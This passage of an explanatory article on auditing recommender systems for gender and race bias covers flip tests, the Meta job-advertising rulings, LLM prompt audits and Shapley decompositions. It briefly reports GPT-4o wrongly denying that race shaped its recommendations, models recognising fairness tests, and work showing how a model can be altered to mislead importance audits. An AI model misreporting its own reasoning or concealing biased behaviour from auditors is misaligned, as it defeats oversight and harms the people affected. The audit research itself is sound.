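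Both accounts can be true of the same board. Women search 20 points less often than men. If discouragement explains half of that difference, 10 points of the gender-blind rule's gap are unfair and 10 are not. Zhu and colleagues' method allows for such a mixture by assigning each user one hidden variable for fair influences and another for unfair ones. To tell them apart, it relies on users' reports of recommendations they found unfair, but most users never report any.

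The board could test whether missing searches reflect a lack of interest by showing the engineering job to a random sample of people who had never searched for engineering and comparing how often women and men applied. If women applied as often as men, the missing searches would be a poor guide to interest. If women applied less often, it would still be unclear whether they were less interested, because discouragement can stop people from applying as easily as it stops them from searching.

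Someone therefore has to decide what to assume when the evidence doesn't settle whether an influence is unfair. Zhu and colleagues take what they call the skeptical view, which treats every influence of a sensitive attribute as discriminatory until it is justified. This seems right for jobs, because never hearing about a vacancy can deprive someone of a career, while an unwanted advertisement wastes only a few seconds. For songs, missing a good recommendation and getting an unwanted one do about equal harm, so the skeptical view is harder to defend.

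### Who gets worse recommendations

The same difficulty arises when measuring recommendation quality. In the best-known early study, from 2018, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues found that recommendation quality differed significantly between men and women on two datasets, and between age groups on one of them.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated and extended the work. They used MovieLens 1M and a Last.fm dataset of 358,868 listeners, of whom 67% were men and 24% women, with no gender recorded for the rest. They trained a matrix factorization model with 50-dimensional embeddings on each dataset, hid 20% of the test users' interactions, and scored a list of 1,000 recommendations for each of those users.

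Average nDCG was higher for men than for women on both datasets. It also fell steadily with age. The 2018 study had not shown this age trend, which appeared on Last.fm when Neophytou and colleagues sorted listeners into age groups of roughly equal size. Listeners from countries with many users in the data also got better recommendations, but there was no such trend by national income.

The gender result is less robust. On Last.fm, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000 if the groups were equal, but that probability doesn't measure the size of the gap. Neophytou and colleagues present the group averages only as charts. With two other quality measures, the difference between men and women was no longer significant on Last.fm, and on MovieLens it remained significant with only one of the two.

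To explain the differences, they then trained a second model to predict each user's nDCG from age, gender, country, number of interactions and taste for popular items. As a control, they added the last digit of the user's ID, which should have had no effect. The number of interactions was the best predictor, followed by taste for popular items. They measured that taste as the largest p for which p% of the user's items had each reached at least p% of the other users. On MovieLens, people with popular tastes got better recommendations. On Last.fm, people with either very popular or very unusual tastes got better recommendations than those in between.

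Neophytou and colleagues sorted Last.fm listeners into seven bands by number of plays. Activity varied by age and gender. The lowest band contained 24% of listeners aged 34 or over and 11% of those aged 18 or under, as well as 16% of women and 13% of men. The top band contained 9% of the older listeners and 17% of the younger ones, as well as 11% of women and 16% of men.

The system can learn more from heavy users, so differences in activity probably explain some of the gap in recommendation quality between groups. Whether that makes the gap acceptable depends on why some people use the service less. They may have less time for music, or they may have drifted away because the recommendations were poor, in which case the service caused the low activity that seems to explain the gap. Neophytou and colleagues warn of this cycle, but their data cannot separate the two explanations because they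 do not track users as they leave.

The least active Last.fm listeners got better recommendations than slightly more active ones. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that disappointed listeners may come back only for very mainstream music, which is easy to predict. If so, measured quality would be high for people who had mostly stopped using the service.

The music data date from 2010 or earlier, the film ratings are even older, and the recommender was a simple factorization model. The results show that such gaps occur but give little idea of their size in a current system.

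### Job advertisements on Facebook

In 2025 two European equality bodies ruled on a real case like the job board example. The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaigning organisation, which paid Facebook to run job advertisements and then checked who saw them. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

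MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for mechanics were men and 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for preschool teachers were women. Ekklesia reported that in the Netherlands, the audience for a receptionist job advertisement was 97% female and the audience for a chef job advertisement was 79% male.

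These figures are shares of an audience, while demographic parity compares the share of men who see the job with the share of women who do. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the audience share can be converted into the ratio between those two shares. The invented board's audience is 95/(95 + 30) = 76% male, so a man is about three times as likely as a woman to see the job. If Facebook could have shown the mechanic's job to equal numbers of men and women, an audience that was 90.9% male would mean that a man was ten times as likely as a woman to see it.

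The skew varied with the type of job, so neither unequal numbers of men and women nor a higher price for reaching one sex, both of which are possible, can explain all of it. Anything that pushed every advertisement toward men would have pushed the one for the preschool job the same way.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had engaged in indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put people of one sex at a disadvantage. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, the test results created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut, and Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found. This is close to the skeptical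 view, with a measured gap triggering the presumption.

Meta could defend the difference as a result of users' free preferences. When Global Witness complained to British regulators in an earlier case, a Facebook spokesperson replied that the system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. Meta also says that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That rules out the employer as the source of the skew and leaves Meta's delivery system. Meta had already changed that system for job advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there, so such a change was evidently possible.

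The French decision followed on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) names Meta as the company. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) does not name the platform but reports that 94% of the people who saw a childcare job were women and 85% of those who saw a pilot job were men. The watchdog concluded that the system harmed both sexes because each missed jobs in fields where most workers are of the other sex, and women faced a further loss if those jobs paid better. It gave the platform three months to make its job advertisements non-discriminatory. Neither body's decision is binding, and Meta rejected the French one.

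The Dutch Institute did not find age discrimination, although some advertisements had reached certain age groups more than others in the same tests. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights organisation that brought the complaint, told Anadolu Ajansı about this but did not explain why. The Institute may have thought the age differences were too small or easier to justify.

Bannor also said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used age, interests, location and gender, among other data. Gender could therefore affect the algorithm's output directly, and probably also indirectly through interests and past clicks. The campaigners could measure the skew in the audience but couldn't tell how much each input contributed to it. Meta has the data to do this, and under the Dutch ruling it should have been checking.

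## Changing one attribute and watching the recommendation

The operator of a recommender can do a flip test by running the system twice for the same user, once with the recorded attribute and once with a different value, and comparing the results. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, any difference must come from the attribute. Repeating the test for many users gives a flip rate, the share of users whose result changes. Global Witness could not run this test on Facebook because an advertiser cannot edit a user's profile.

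### What flips on the job board

A man with no career break and no engineering searches scores 0.50 and sees the engineering job. If the auditor records him as a woman, he scores 0.40 and doesn't see it. These men make up 90% × 50% = 45% of men. Women with the same history make up 60% × 70% = 42% of women, and each of them would see the job if the auditor recorded her as a man. Changing the recorded gender doesn't change the result for anyone else.

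The board deducts 0.10 from every woman's score, yet changing gender does not flip the recommendation for 58% of women. Those who have searched for engineering see the job despite the deduction, and those with a career break and no search would not see it even without the deduction. So the flip rate depends on how many people are near the cut-off as well as on how much gender counts. An auditor who can see the scores should compare those too. On this board, changing gender moves every score by exactly 0.10.

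The flip test detects only direct influence. Two other rules gave men and women the same average scores as the board's actual rule did, but the test gives a different result for each of the three.

| Rule | Men who flip | Women who flip | Men who see the job | Women who see the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board's actual rule | 45% | 42% | 95% | 30% |
| Breaks and searches only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
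| Gender only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The rule that ignores gender passes the test perfectly and still shows the job to 20 points more men than women.

### A flip test on film ratings

Shithy and colleagues ran the test on MovieLens 1M, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a like. They trained a logistic regression to predict likes from the user's gender, age and occupation and the film's genres. This model adds up a weight for each feature, much as the job board does, and converts the total into a probability. When they swapped the user's gender, the prediction changed in 4.32% of cases.

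The rate was higher in some groups, at 6.5% for users under 18 and 9.5% for writers. These differences probably reflect how close people are to the cut-off rather than gender mattering more for writers, because changing gender in a model that only adds weights moves everyone's total by the same amount. The model predicted a like for 66% of the writers' ratings and 94% of those by users aged 55 or over, and predictions as lopsided as the older users' seldom change.

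This model is a weak stand-in for a recommender. It has no record of what anyone has watched, so two users of the same gender, age and occupation always get the same predictions. It was right 59.38% of the time, but about 57.5% of the ratings are likes, so a model that always predicted a like would do nearly as well. It also adds the same amount for gender to every film's score, so changing a user's gender cannot change the order of the films. If the researchers had compared top-10 lists instead of yes-or-no predictions, the flip rate would have been zero. They acknowledge that they tested only yes-or-no outcomes and leave rankings to future work.

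### Why swapping the answers does not remove the influence

Shithy and colleagues also propose a repair called selective neutralization. If changing a user's gender changes the prediction, the system uses the prediction for the other gender. This requires no retraining. They report that the flip rate fell from 4.32% to 2.33%, while accuracy fell only from 59.38% to 59.04%. The share of positive predictions rose from 80.83% to 85.20% for men and fell from 88.27% to 84.10% for women, so a 7.4-point gap in favour of women became a 1.1-point gap in favour of men.

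The repair reverses the influence of gender instead of removing it. Suppose the model predicts a like for a woman and a dislike for a man whose data are otherwise identical. The repair swaps the two predictions, so the man now gets the like and the woman the dislike. The prediction still depends on gender, and the same people would still flip in a flip test on the repaired system.

With two genders and yes-or-no predictions, the repair has the same effect as giving everyone the model's prediction for the other gender, since the swap changes nothing where the two predictions agree. Shithy and colleagues reject swapping everyone's predictions because it would alter outcomes that are already unbiased, but the results are the same. The flip rate should therefore have stayed at 4.32%, or been zero if they had compared the repaired predictions with the original model's predictions for the other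 gender. The paper does not explain how it arrived at 2.33%.

The other figures are consistent with the swap. Men's positive rate rose by 4.37 points, and 4.4% of their predictions flipped. Women's fell by 4.17 points, and 4.2% of theirs flipped. The two rates ended up nearly equal only because these shifts happen to add up to 8.5 points, slightly more than the original gap of 7.4.

On the job board, the two shifts together are much larger than the gap. The repair stops showing the job to the 45% of men whose recommendation flips and starts showing it to the 42% of women whose recommendation flips, so 50% of men and 72% of women now see it. The gap goes from 65 points in favour of men to 22 points in favour of women. A man with no break and no searches now misses the job, while a woman with the same record sees it.

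### Averaging over the attribute

Scoring each person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and using the average does remove the direct influence. Both versions of a person then have the same score, so changing the gender can't change the recommendation. People on the job board with no break and no searches score (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45, just under the cut-off of 0.46. Only the 50% of men and 30% of women who have searched for engineering see the job. As a result, 45% of men no longer see it, and no additional women do.

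The result depends on the weights. If the woman's score counts for a share w of the average, the people in question score 0.50 − 0.10w, which reaches the cut-off when w is 0.4 or less. With a weight of 0.4, they would all see the job, bringing the totals to 95% of men and 72% of women, a gap of 23 points. With a higher weight, none of them would see it, and the gap would be 20 points. An employer who wants more applicants and a regulator who wants a smaller gap might disagree about which version to use. Both versions have a flip rate of zero, so the flip test cannot help them choose.

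The MovieLens figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap that would remain if the model treated everyone as the same gender. The repair gives each user the model's prediction with their gender label switched, so its results can be used for this estimate. If the model treated everyone as a woman, the positive rates would be 85.20% for men and 88.27% for women. If it treated everyone as a man, they would be 80.83% and 84.10%. Either way, a gap of about 3 points remains, which must come from differences between men and women in age, occupation and the genres they rate.

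### When the attribute is a word

A recommender built on a language model may have no gender column. The designer describes the user's history in a written prompt, and the model returns a list of titles. The auditor can still run a flip test by sending pairs of prompts that contain the same history but differ in one description of the user, such as "male" or "female".

Because the output is a list, the auditor needs to measure how much it changed. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of titles that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten that share nine titles have a similarity of 9/11, or about 0.82.

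*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu, November 2026) reports such a test on MovieLens 1M. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to recommend films by continuing its training on examples of the task. They blocked any title not in the catalogue and made the model choose the most likely word at each step, so that the same prompt would give the same list. The test used 4,995 users, each with a history of ten films and a request for ten more.

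Adding the user's gender to the prompt gave lists with an average similarity of 0.83 to those from the neutral prompt. The similarity between the "male" and "female" lists was 0.81. Roughly one title in ten changed. The fine-tuning prompts had not mentioned gender or age, so the model presumably learned to respond to these words during its original training.

Goksu and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning data to see whether the differences would shrink. One version had equal numbers of examples from men and women, and another had equal numbers from users under 35 and users aged 35 or over. In a third, they added 7,683 questions and answers about the genres and plots of films. The hit rate in the table is the share of users whose next film, held back by the researchers, appeared among the ten recommendations.

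| Attribute | Fine-tuning data | Hit rate | Gap in hit rate between groups | Similarity to neutral list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Original | 12.47% | 0.45 points | 0.83 |
| Gender | Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 points | 0.82 |
| Gender | Film facts added | 12.24% | 0.10 points | 0.83 |
| Age | Original | 12.47% | 0.69 points | 0.82 |
| Age | Balanced by age | 12.39% | 0.38 points | 0.83 |
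| Age | Film facts added | 12.24% | 0.32 points | 0.82 |

Balancing by gender made the recommendations worse and did not reduce the effect of the word. To reach equal numbers, each of the 1,375 women had to supply about 36 examples and each man about 14, so the model may have been trained on too many near-copies of the same women's histories. Balancing by age and adding film facts look better, but the gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion. With 1,375 women and a hit rate of about 12%, chance alone typically moves the gap between men and women by about a percentage point, and Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once. The clearest result is that none of the changes made the lists noticeably less sensitive to the description (last column).

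### Comparing the change with an ordinary rewording

Gender is only one of many things that can change a language model's answers. Goksu and colleagues also sent the same request in five different wordings, none of which mentioned gender or age. The resulting lists had an average similarity of 0.75 to those from the reference wording, a larger change than adding the user's gender produced. The comparison is rough because the model in this test had been trained on a slightly different format of film titles, and the rewordings probably changed more of the prompt than a one-word description did.

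Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that auditors should always compare the effect of swapping an attribute with the effect of a paraphrase that leaves it unchanged. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Someone who had run only the gender swap might have reported a serious bias. Longer paraphrases changed more answers, so a fair comparison needs a paraphrase that alters about as much of the text as the swap does.

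The same researchers give an example of the opposite error. They asked a model whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender. Making the subject a woman cut the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. But the answer changed in only 0.7% more cases than after a paraphrase, because the model was usually too confident for the shift to change its answer. Similarly, most women on the job board lose 0.10 but their recommendation does not flip. A flip rate can overstate the influence of gender when the model is unstable and understate it when the model is confident, so an auditor needs both a paraphrase for comparison and, where the system provides them, the probabilities behind the answer.

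Some models also give different answers to identical prompts. To measure this, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, ran 500 cases twice with nothing changed. Subtracting the rate at which answers differ between identical runs is not enough. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's own randomness, but 12 of those disappeared in the comparison with a paraphrase.

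The design of the test can also determine the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. The applications differed only in the name, which suggested the applicant's race and gender. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference. When one application appeared under four names side by side, the models ranked all four as tied every time, as they did when the four differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models described such requests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked what they were for.

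A model should rank identical applications as tied, but that result is little evidence of how it would rank real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed applications of varying quality, so that no single request looked like a test, and again found no reliable difference by race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender. When a recommender's prompt includes a list of candidate items to rank, an auditor comparing two users has to keep the list in the same order for both.

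### Names, pronouns and other hints

Few people begin a request to a language model by stating their gender. They are more likely to reveal it through a name, a pronoun, an email address or a mention of a club.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, gave versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 a user's reading or job history together with a popular first name. Users with male names got more political news, and users with female names got more on health, art and sport. In job recommendations, users with female names got more medical posts, and users with male names got more service work. Differences in recommendation quality between groups were two to four times as large with names as with explicit words such as "female" or "white". This may be because developers trained the models to respond evenly to the explicit words but not to names.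 These models are now several generations old, so the difference may not be the same size in current ones.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that explicit statements had a larger effect than indirect cues. They sent about 120,000 invented requests for universities and neighbourhoods to seven chatbots. Some stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some mentioned an organisation associated with a racial group, and some used a dialect. All three could shift the recommendations toward places with more residents or students of the user's race, though dialect did so only occasionally and slightly. They measured the racial make-up of the recommended places, while Xu and colleagues measured how well rankings matched people's past clicks, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other.

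Kantharuban and colleagues also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. When GPT-4o told Black users that it had not, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to them were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who had revealed nothing about their race. Auditors should therefore compare the lists rather than rely on the chatbot's answers.

Their results show another problem with the neutral prompt. Users who revealed nothing got recommendations much like those for white users, so the "neutral" list already suited one group best. An auditor who just compares each group's list with the neutral one may conclude that the system treats only white users normally. Comparing the groups with each other, as Goksu and colleagues did for "male" and "female", avoids this problem.

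The conclusion of a test can depend on the kind of hint used to signal the attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares hints such as names, dialect and explicit labels. Changing the kind of hint changed the responses more than changing the group did. Explicit labels isolate the attribute best but are the least realistic. Names are realistic but also suggest class, age and nationality, so a test with names does not isolate gender. *EQUITRIAGE* partly addresses this by swapping the name and gender together in one test and only the gender in another.

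### Asking the model to be fair

Prompts also offer an easy way to reduce an attribute's influence, because a designer or even a user can tell the model to ignore it. Other methods need access to the model's internal numbers. For example, *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) uses a projection to remove an attribute's signal from them.

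*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, March 2026) tested this with three small open models from the Gemma, LLaMa and Mistral families. Each prompt listed ten news articles or jobs from a user's history and asked for five more. The neutral version used the words "this user". The other versions replaced those words with one of nine hints, three for gender ("him", "her" and "them") and six social roles for age, such as "a college student" or "a retired individual".

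They ran each version with a plain template and with three that added a fairness instruction. One described the model as an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate. Another instructed it to reflect on possible biases and not to favour any group. The third specified the attribute, as in "not biased with regards to" gender.

The fairness score measures how much the similarity between each group's list and the neutral list varies across groups. The best result came from LLaMa on job recommendations, with roles that suggest age and the instruction to reflect on biases. The variation fell by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054.

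Other combinations got worse. For Gemma on jobs, all three instructions raised the gap between the most and least affected gender hints from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. For LLaMa on news, the score for matching what people had read fell from 0.61 to about 0.46 under two of the three instructions.

The measure can also be misleading because it is low whether every group's list is equally close to the neutral one or equally far from it. Rotar and colleagues point out that the scores for age on news were nearly perfect because adding any role changed almost the whole list.

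The instruction that named the attribute sometimes overcorrected. When the prompt used "her", the model recommended many more articles about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. A woman who reads about business and football would have received news about women because of an instruction meant to prevent gender bias. Naming the attribute probably drew the model's output toward it. The broader instruction to reflect on biases gave the most balanced wording across the three pronouns.

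A change in the list may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences rather than a fault, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*. A retired person may well want different job suggestions from a college student, and someone who writes "I am Black" when asking about universities may want the answer to take it into account. The survey describes other tests that measure whether recommendations are equally useful to each group, though these depend on a good estimate of what people want. The flip test is easier to interpret when the attribute should plainly make no difference, as with gender and the engineering job.

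### What the test holds fixed

Because the flip test leaves proxies such as career breaks unchanged, it cannot detect influence that runs through them.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which such a test would show almost no effect. Three language models repeatedly picked 10 out of 100 Twitter posts. As in *Polarization by Default*, the attributes belong to the people who wrote the posts. When the models saw only the text, the share of posts by authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rejected ones. The models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by authors under 25. When the models already had the text and figures such as likes, also telling them each author's age,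 gender and other characteristics changed the selection little. Measuring how much of a gap comes from proxies such as topic requires a separate calculation.

Changing one attribute while holding everything else fixed can also produce impossible profiles. If the board recorded the reason for a career break, changing a woman's gender could create a man on maternity leave. Such a record would never have appeared in the training data, so the model's output might not show anything about how it treats real men. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out patients with pregnancy-related, ovarian or prostate complaints for this reason. Shithy and colleagues accept that their altered profiles may be implausible and use them only to probe the model. That is reasonable for a first check, but an auditor should not count a changed recommendation for an impossible profile as harm to a real person.

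Changing one attribute at a time can miss people whom the system penalises twice. Suppose the board also took 0.10 from the scores of users over 50. A woman over 50 with no break and no searches would score 0.30. Changing only her gender or only her age would raise her score to 0.40, and she still would not see the job. Changing both would raise it to 0.50, and she would see it.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) compares each woman with a realistic man, so that proxies for gender change along with gender and no comparison uses an impossible combination of features. It pairs women with men so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible and the male partners together have the same mix of features as men in general. It then counts the women whose result differs from their partner's.

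On the job board, the method pairs the 5% of men who do not see the engineering job with women who have the same record. Another 65% of women do not see the job although the men paired with them do, compared with the 42% that the ordinary flip test finds. Black and colleagues stress that such a difference does not prove that gender caused the result, and somebody has to decide which people count as similar. The women in the 65% also miss the job for different reasons, and the pairing does not separate the deduction for being a woman from the effects of career breaks and searches.

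## Dividing a group difference among the input features

An auditor who has the inputs and can run the model can divide the job board's gap among the features so that the shares add up to the whole gap. This separates the deduction for being a woman from the effects of career breaks and searches. The method applies the Shapley value to a gap between groups instead of to one person's score.

### From one score to a gap between groups

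The usual method, SHAP, explains a single score by comparing it with the average score. The woman with a career break and no engineering search scores 0.20, while the average user scores 0.52. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a score is a weighted sum of features, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. A quarter of all users have had a career break, so hers contributes −0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.15. Her gender contributes −0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.05, and the lack of a search contributes 0.30 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.12. These contributions add up to −0.32, the difference between her score and the average.

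People commonly rank a model's features by the average absolute value of these contributions over all users. On the job board, this gives 0.144 for searches, 0.075 for career breaks and 0.05 for gender. Gender comes last, although it contributes more than either of the others to the gap between men's and women's average scores. The ranking measures how much a feature changes scores overall, and most of the variation due to searches is within each gender.

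Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, adapted the Shapley value to the gap itself. The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features without i, and v(S) is the value of S alone. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the value i adds when it joins them.

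Everything depends on the choice of v. Begley and colleagues replace the model's output f(x) with

g(x) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a),

where a is 0 for men and 1 for women, and p(a) is the group's share of users. Since each group makes up half of the job board's users, this doubles every man's score and turns every woman's into minus double. The average of g over all users is therefore the men's average score minus the women's, or 0.22.

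To find v(S), the method keeps a person's own values for the features in S, fills in the others from randomly chosen users, and averages the result. The sign in g always follows the person's real gender, even when another user's value fills the gender column. With no features kept, men and women have the same expected score and v is zero. With all of them kept, v is 0.22. The shares must therefore add up to the gap:

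Σ φᵢ = E[f | man] − E[f | woman].

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, uses a shorter method. It computes ordinary SHAP values for everyone, then subtracts each feature's average value among women from its average among men. The two methods give the same numbers if they fill in missing features in the same way, because multiplying a score by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by that constant. On the job board, gender contributes an average of +0.05 to men's scores and −0.05 to women's, so it contributes 0.10 to the gap.

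For a rule that only adds and subtracts weighted features, each feature's share of the group difference is its weight times the difference between the group means. The career break's share is −0.20 × (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.06, and the search's is 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.06. The same calculation distinguishes between the three rules that give identical average scores.

| Rule | Gender | Career breaks | Searches | Gap |
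|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board's actual rule | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Breaks and searches only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Gender only | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

Features with equal shares of a group difference can need different remedies. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, point out that reducing a feature's role may close a gap by making both groups worse off. On the job board, breaks and searches each contribute 0.06 to the difference in average scores. Dropping the deduction for breaks would raise men's average score by 0.02 and women's by 0.08. Dropping the credit for searches would lower men's by 0.15 and women's by 0.09. An auditor should therefore report how a feature affects each group's scores as well as its share of the difference.

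### The gap in who sees the job

The auditor needs the full formula for the decision to show the job, because the effect of each feature depends on the others. Being a woman, for instance, makes no difference for a user who has searched for engineering. The table lists the chance of seeing the job when the auditor keeps only some of a user's real features and fills in the rest from random users.

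| Features kept | Men | Women | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Gender | 83.5% | 40% | 43.5 |
| Breaks | 62.5% | 55% | 7.5 |
| Searches | 72.5% | 61.5% | 11 |
| Gender and breaks | 94% | 40% | 54 |
| Gender and searches | 87.5% | 30% | 57.5 |
| Breaks and searches | 72.5% | 51% | 21.5 |
| All | 95% | 30% | 65 |

Three features can be added in six orders. Gender adds 43.5 points in the two orders where it comes first. When it comes second, it adds 46.5 points, whether it follows breaks (54 − 7.5) or searches (57.5 − 11). In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 65 − 21.5 = 43.5 points. Its average over the six orders is 44.5 points. The same calculation gives 8.5 points for breaks and 12 for searches, and the three shares add up to 65.

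Gender thus accounts for 45% of the gap in scores but 68% of the gap in who sees the job, so an auditor who divides only the score gap would understate its importance. However, dropping the deduction for women would close 42 points of the gap rather than the 44.5 attributed to gender, because the Shapley value also averages over artificial situations in which other people's breaks and searches replace the real ones.

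Begley and colleagues also adapt the method to other standards of fairness by changing the weights in g and the people it averages over. For instance, to study equal quality, the auditor would average only over people who went on to apply for the job.

### What happens when the designers remove gender

Suppose the board deletes the gender column and refits its rule by least squares, choosing the starting value and two remaining weights that minimise the squared differences from the old scores. The deduction for a career break grows from 0.20 to about 0.239, and the credit for a search grows from 0.30 to about 0.318. Gender's share of the gap is now zero, but breaks account for 0.0716 and searches for 0.0637, so a gap of about 0.135 remains.

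Deleting gender without refitting would have left a gap of 0.12. The extra 0.015 is part of gender's old effect, which refitting moved onto breaks and searches because they help predict who is a woman. The best possible guess of gender from these two features is right only 65% of the time, and better proxies would have preserved much more of the effect.

Begley and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people from a US census. They trained a small neural network on 12 features, including sex, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty whenever changing a person's sex changed the output. Afterwards sex had no effect on the output, and its share of the gap between men and women in average predicted probability fell to zero. But the new model made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of the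 people in the test data, and the gap itself fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

The shares of two other features, marital status and relationship, had grown instead. The relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it nearly reveals a person's sex. This is presumably why 95% of the gap remained here, compared with only about 60% on the job board.

The zero for sex was correct, because the model no longer used that feature, but it does not show that the model was fair. A reader looking for sex in a list of features may not notice that relationship has taken its place.

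An operator could also produce such a zero on purpose. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, showed how to modify a trained model so that many popular measures of feature importance become misleading while its accuracy barely changes. This can hide the model's discriminatory use of a sensitive attribute such as gender from an auditor who checks only that attribute's importance.

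The total is much harder to manipulate than the individual shares. An operator can move credit from gender to a proxy, but the shares must still add up to the gap, which the auditor can measure without using a feature-based explanation. To reduce the total, the operator has to reduce the gap itself. The total therefore contains no information beyond the gap. The method only adds information about how the gap is divided among the features, and an operator can influence that division.

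Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that no method that explains a finished model from outside can certify that its reasoning is fair, because that is a causal question that data cannot answer without causal assumptions. On the job board, searches account for 0.06 of the gap in scores, but an auditor cannot tell from the shares whether women search less by choice or because they are discouraged. The division still helps the auditor decide which features to investigate first.

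### Shares that cancel

The total of the shares measures the group difference only in the outcome that the auditor divided. Suppose the board replaced its deduction of 0.10 for women with a bonus of 0.12. Gender's share would be −0.12, the shares of breaks and searches would stay at 0.06 each, and the gap in average scores would be zero. But a woman with a career break and no search would score 0.42 and still not be shown the job. The board would show it to 72% of women and 95% of men. Begley and colleagues' total has the same limit, because it measures the difference in predicted probabilities. This equals the difference in decisions only if the system decides by a random draw with those probabilities, and recommenders generally sort by score and apply a cutoff instead.

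The example also shows how opposing shares can cancel. Begley and colleagues found this when they corrected their income model. They kept the original network and trained a second one to adjust its output until men and women received similar predictions. In the corrected model, the effects of marital status and other features remained, but the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset them.

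Equal group averages may be enough for someone who wants only that, but they do not mean that the model ignores sex, and individuals can still fare very differently. With the bonus on the job board, a woman with no break and no search scores 0.62, while a man with the same record scores 0.50. An auditor who finds no gap should still compute each feature's share and report it with its sign.

### Features that overlap

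When features are related, the result depends on how the method fills in missing features. The interventional version draws the missing values from random users, regardless of the person's known values. The main alternative, the observational version, draws them from users who share the known values. If the auditor knows only that a person is a woman, the observational version fills in career breaks at the women's rate of 40%, while the interventional version uses the overall rate of 25%.

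The two versions divide the job board's gap in scores differently.

| Rule | Version | Gender | Breaks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rule | Interventional | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Actual rule | Observational | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Breaks and searches only | Interventional | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Breaks and searches only | Observational | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The observational version assigns half of the gap to gender even for a rule that doesn't use it. Women have more breaks and fewer searches, so knowing that somebody is a woman lowers her expected score, and the method attributes that decrease to gender. Neither version is wrong. The interventional version identifies the features that the model uses, which an auditor needs in order to tell direct influence from proxies, while the observational version identifies the features that carry information about the result.

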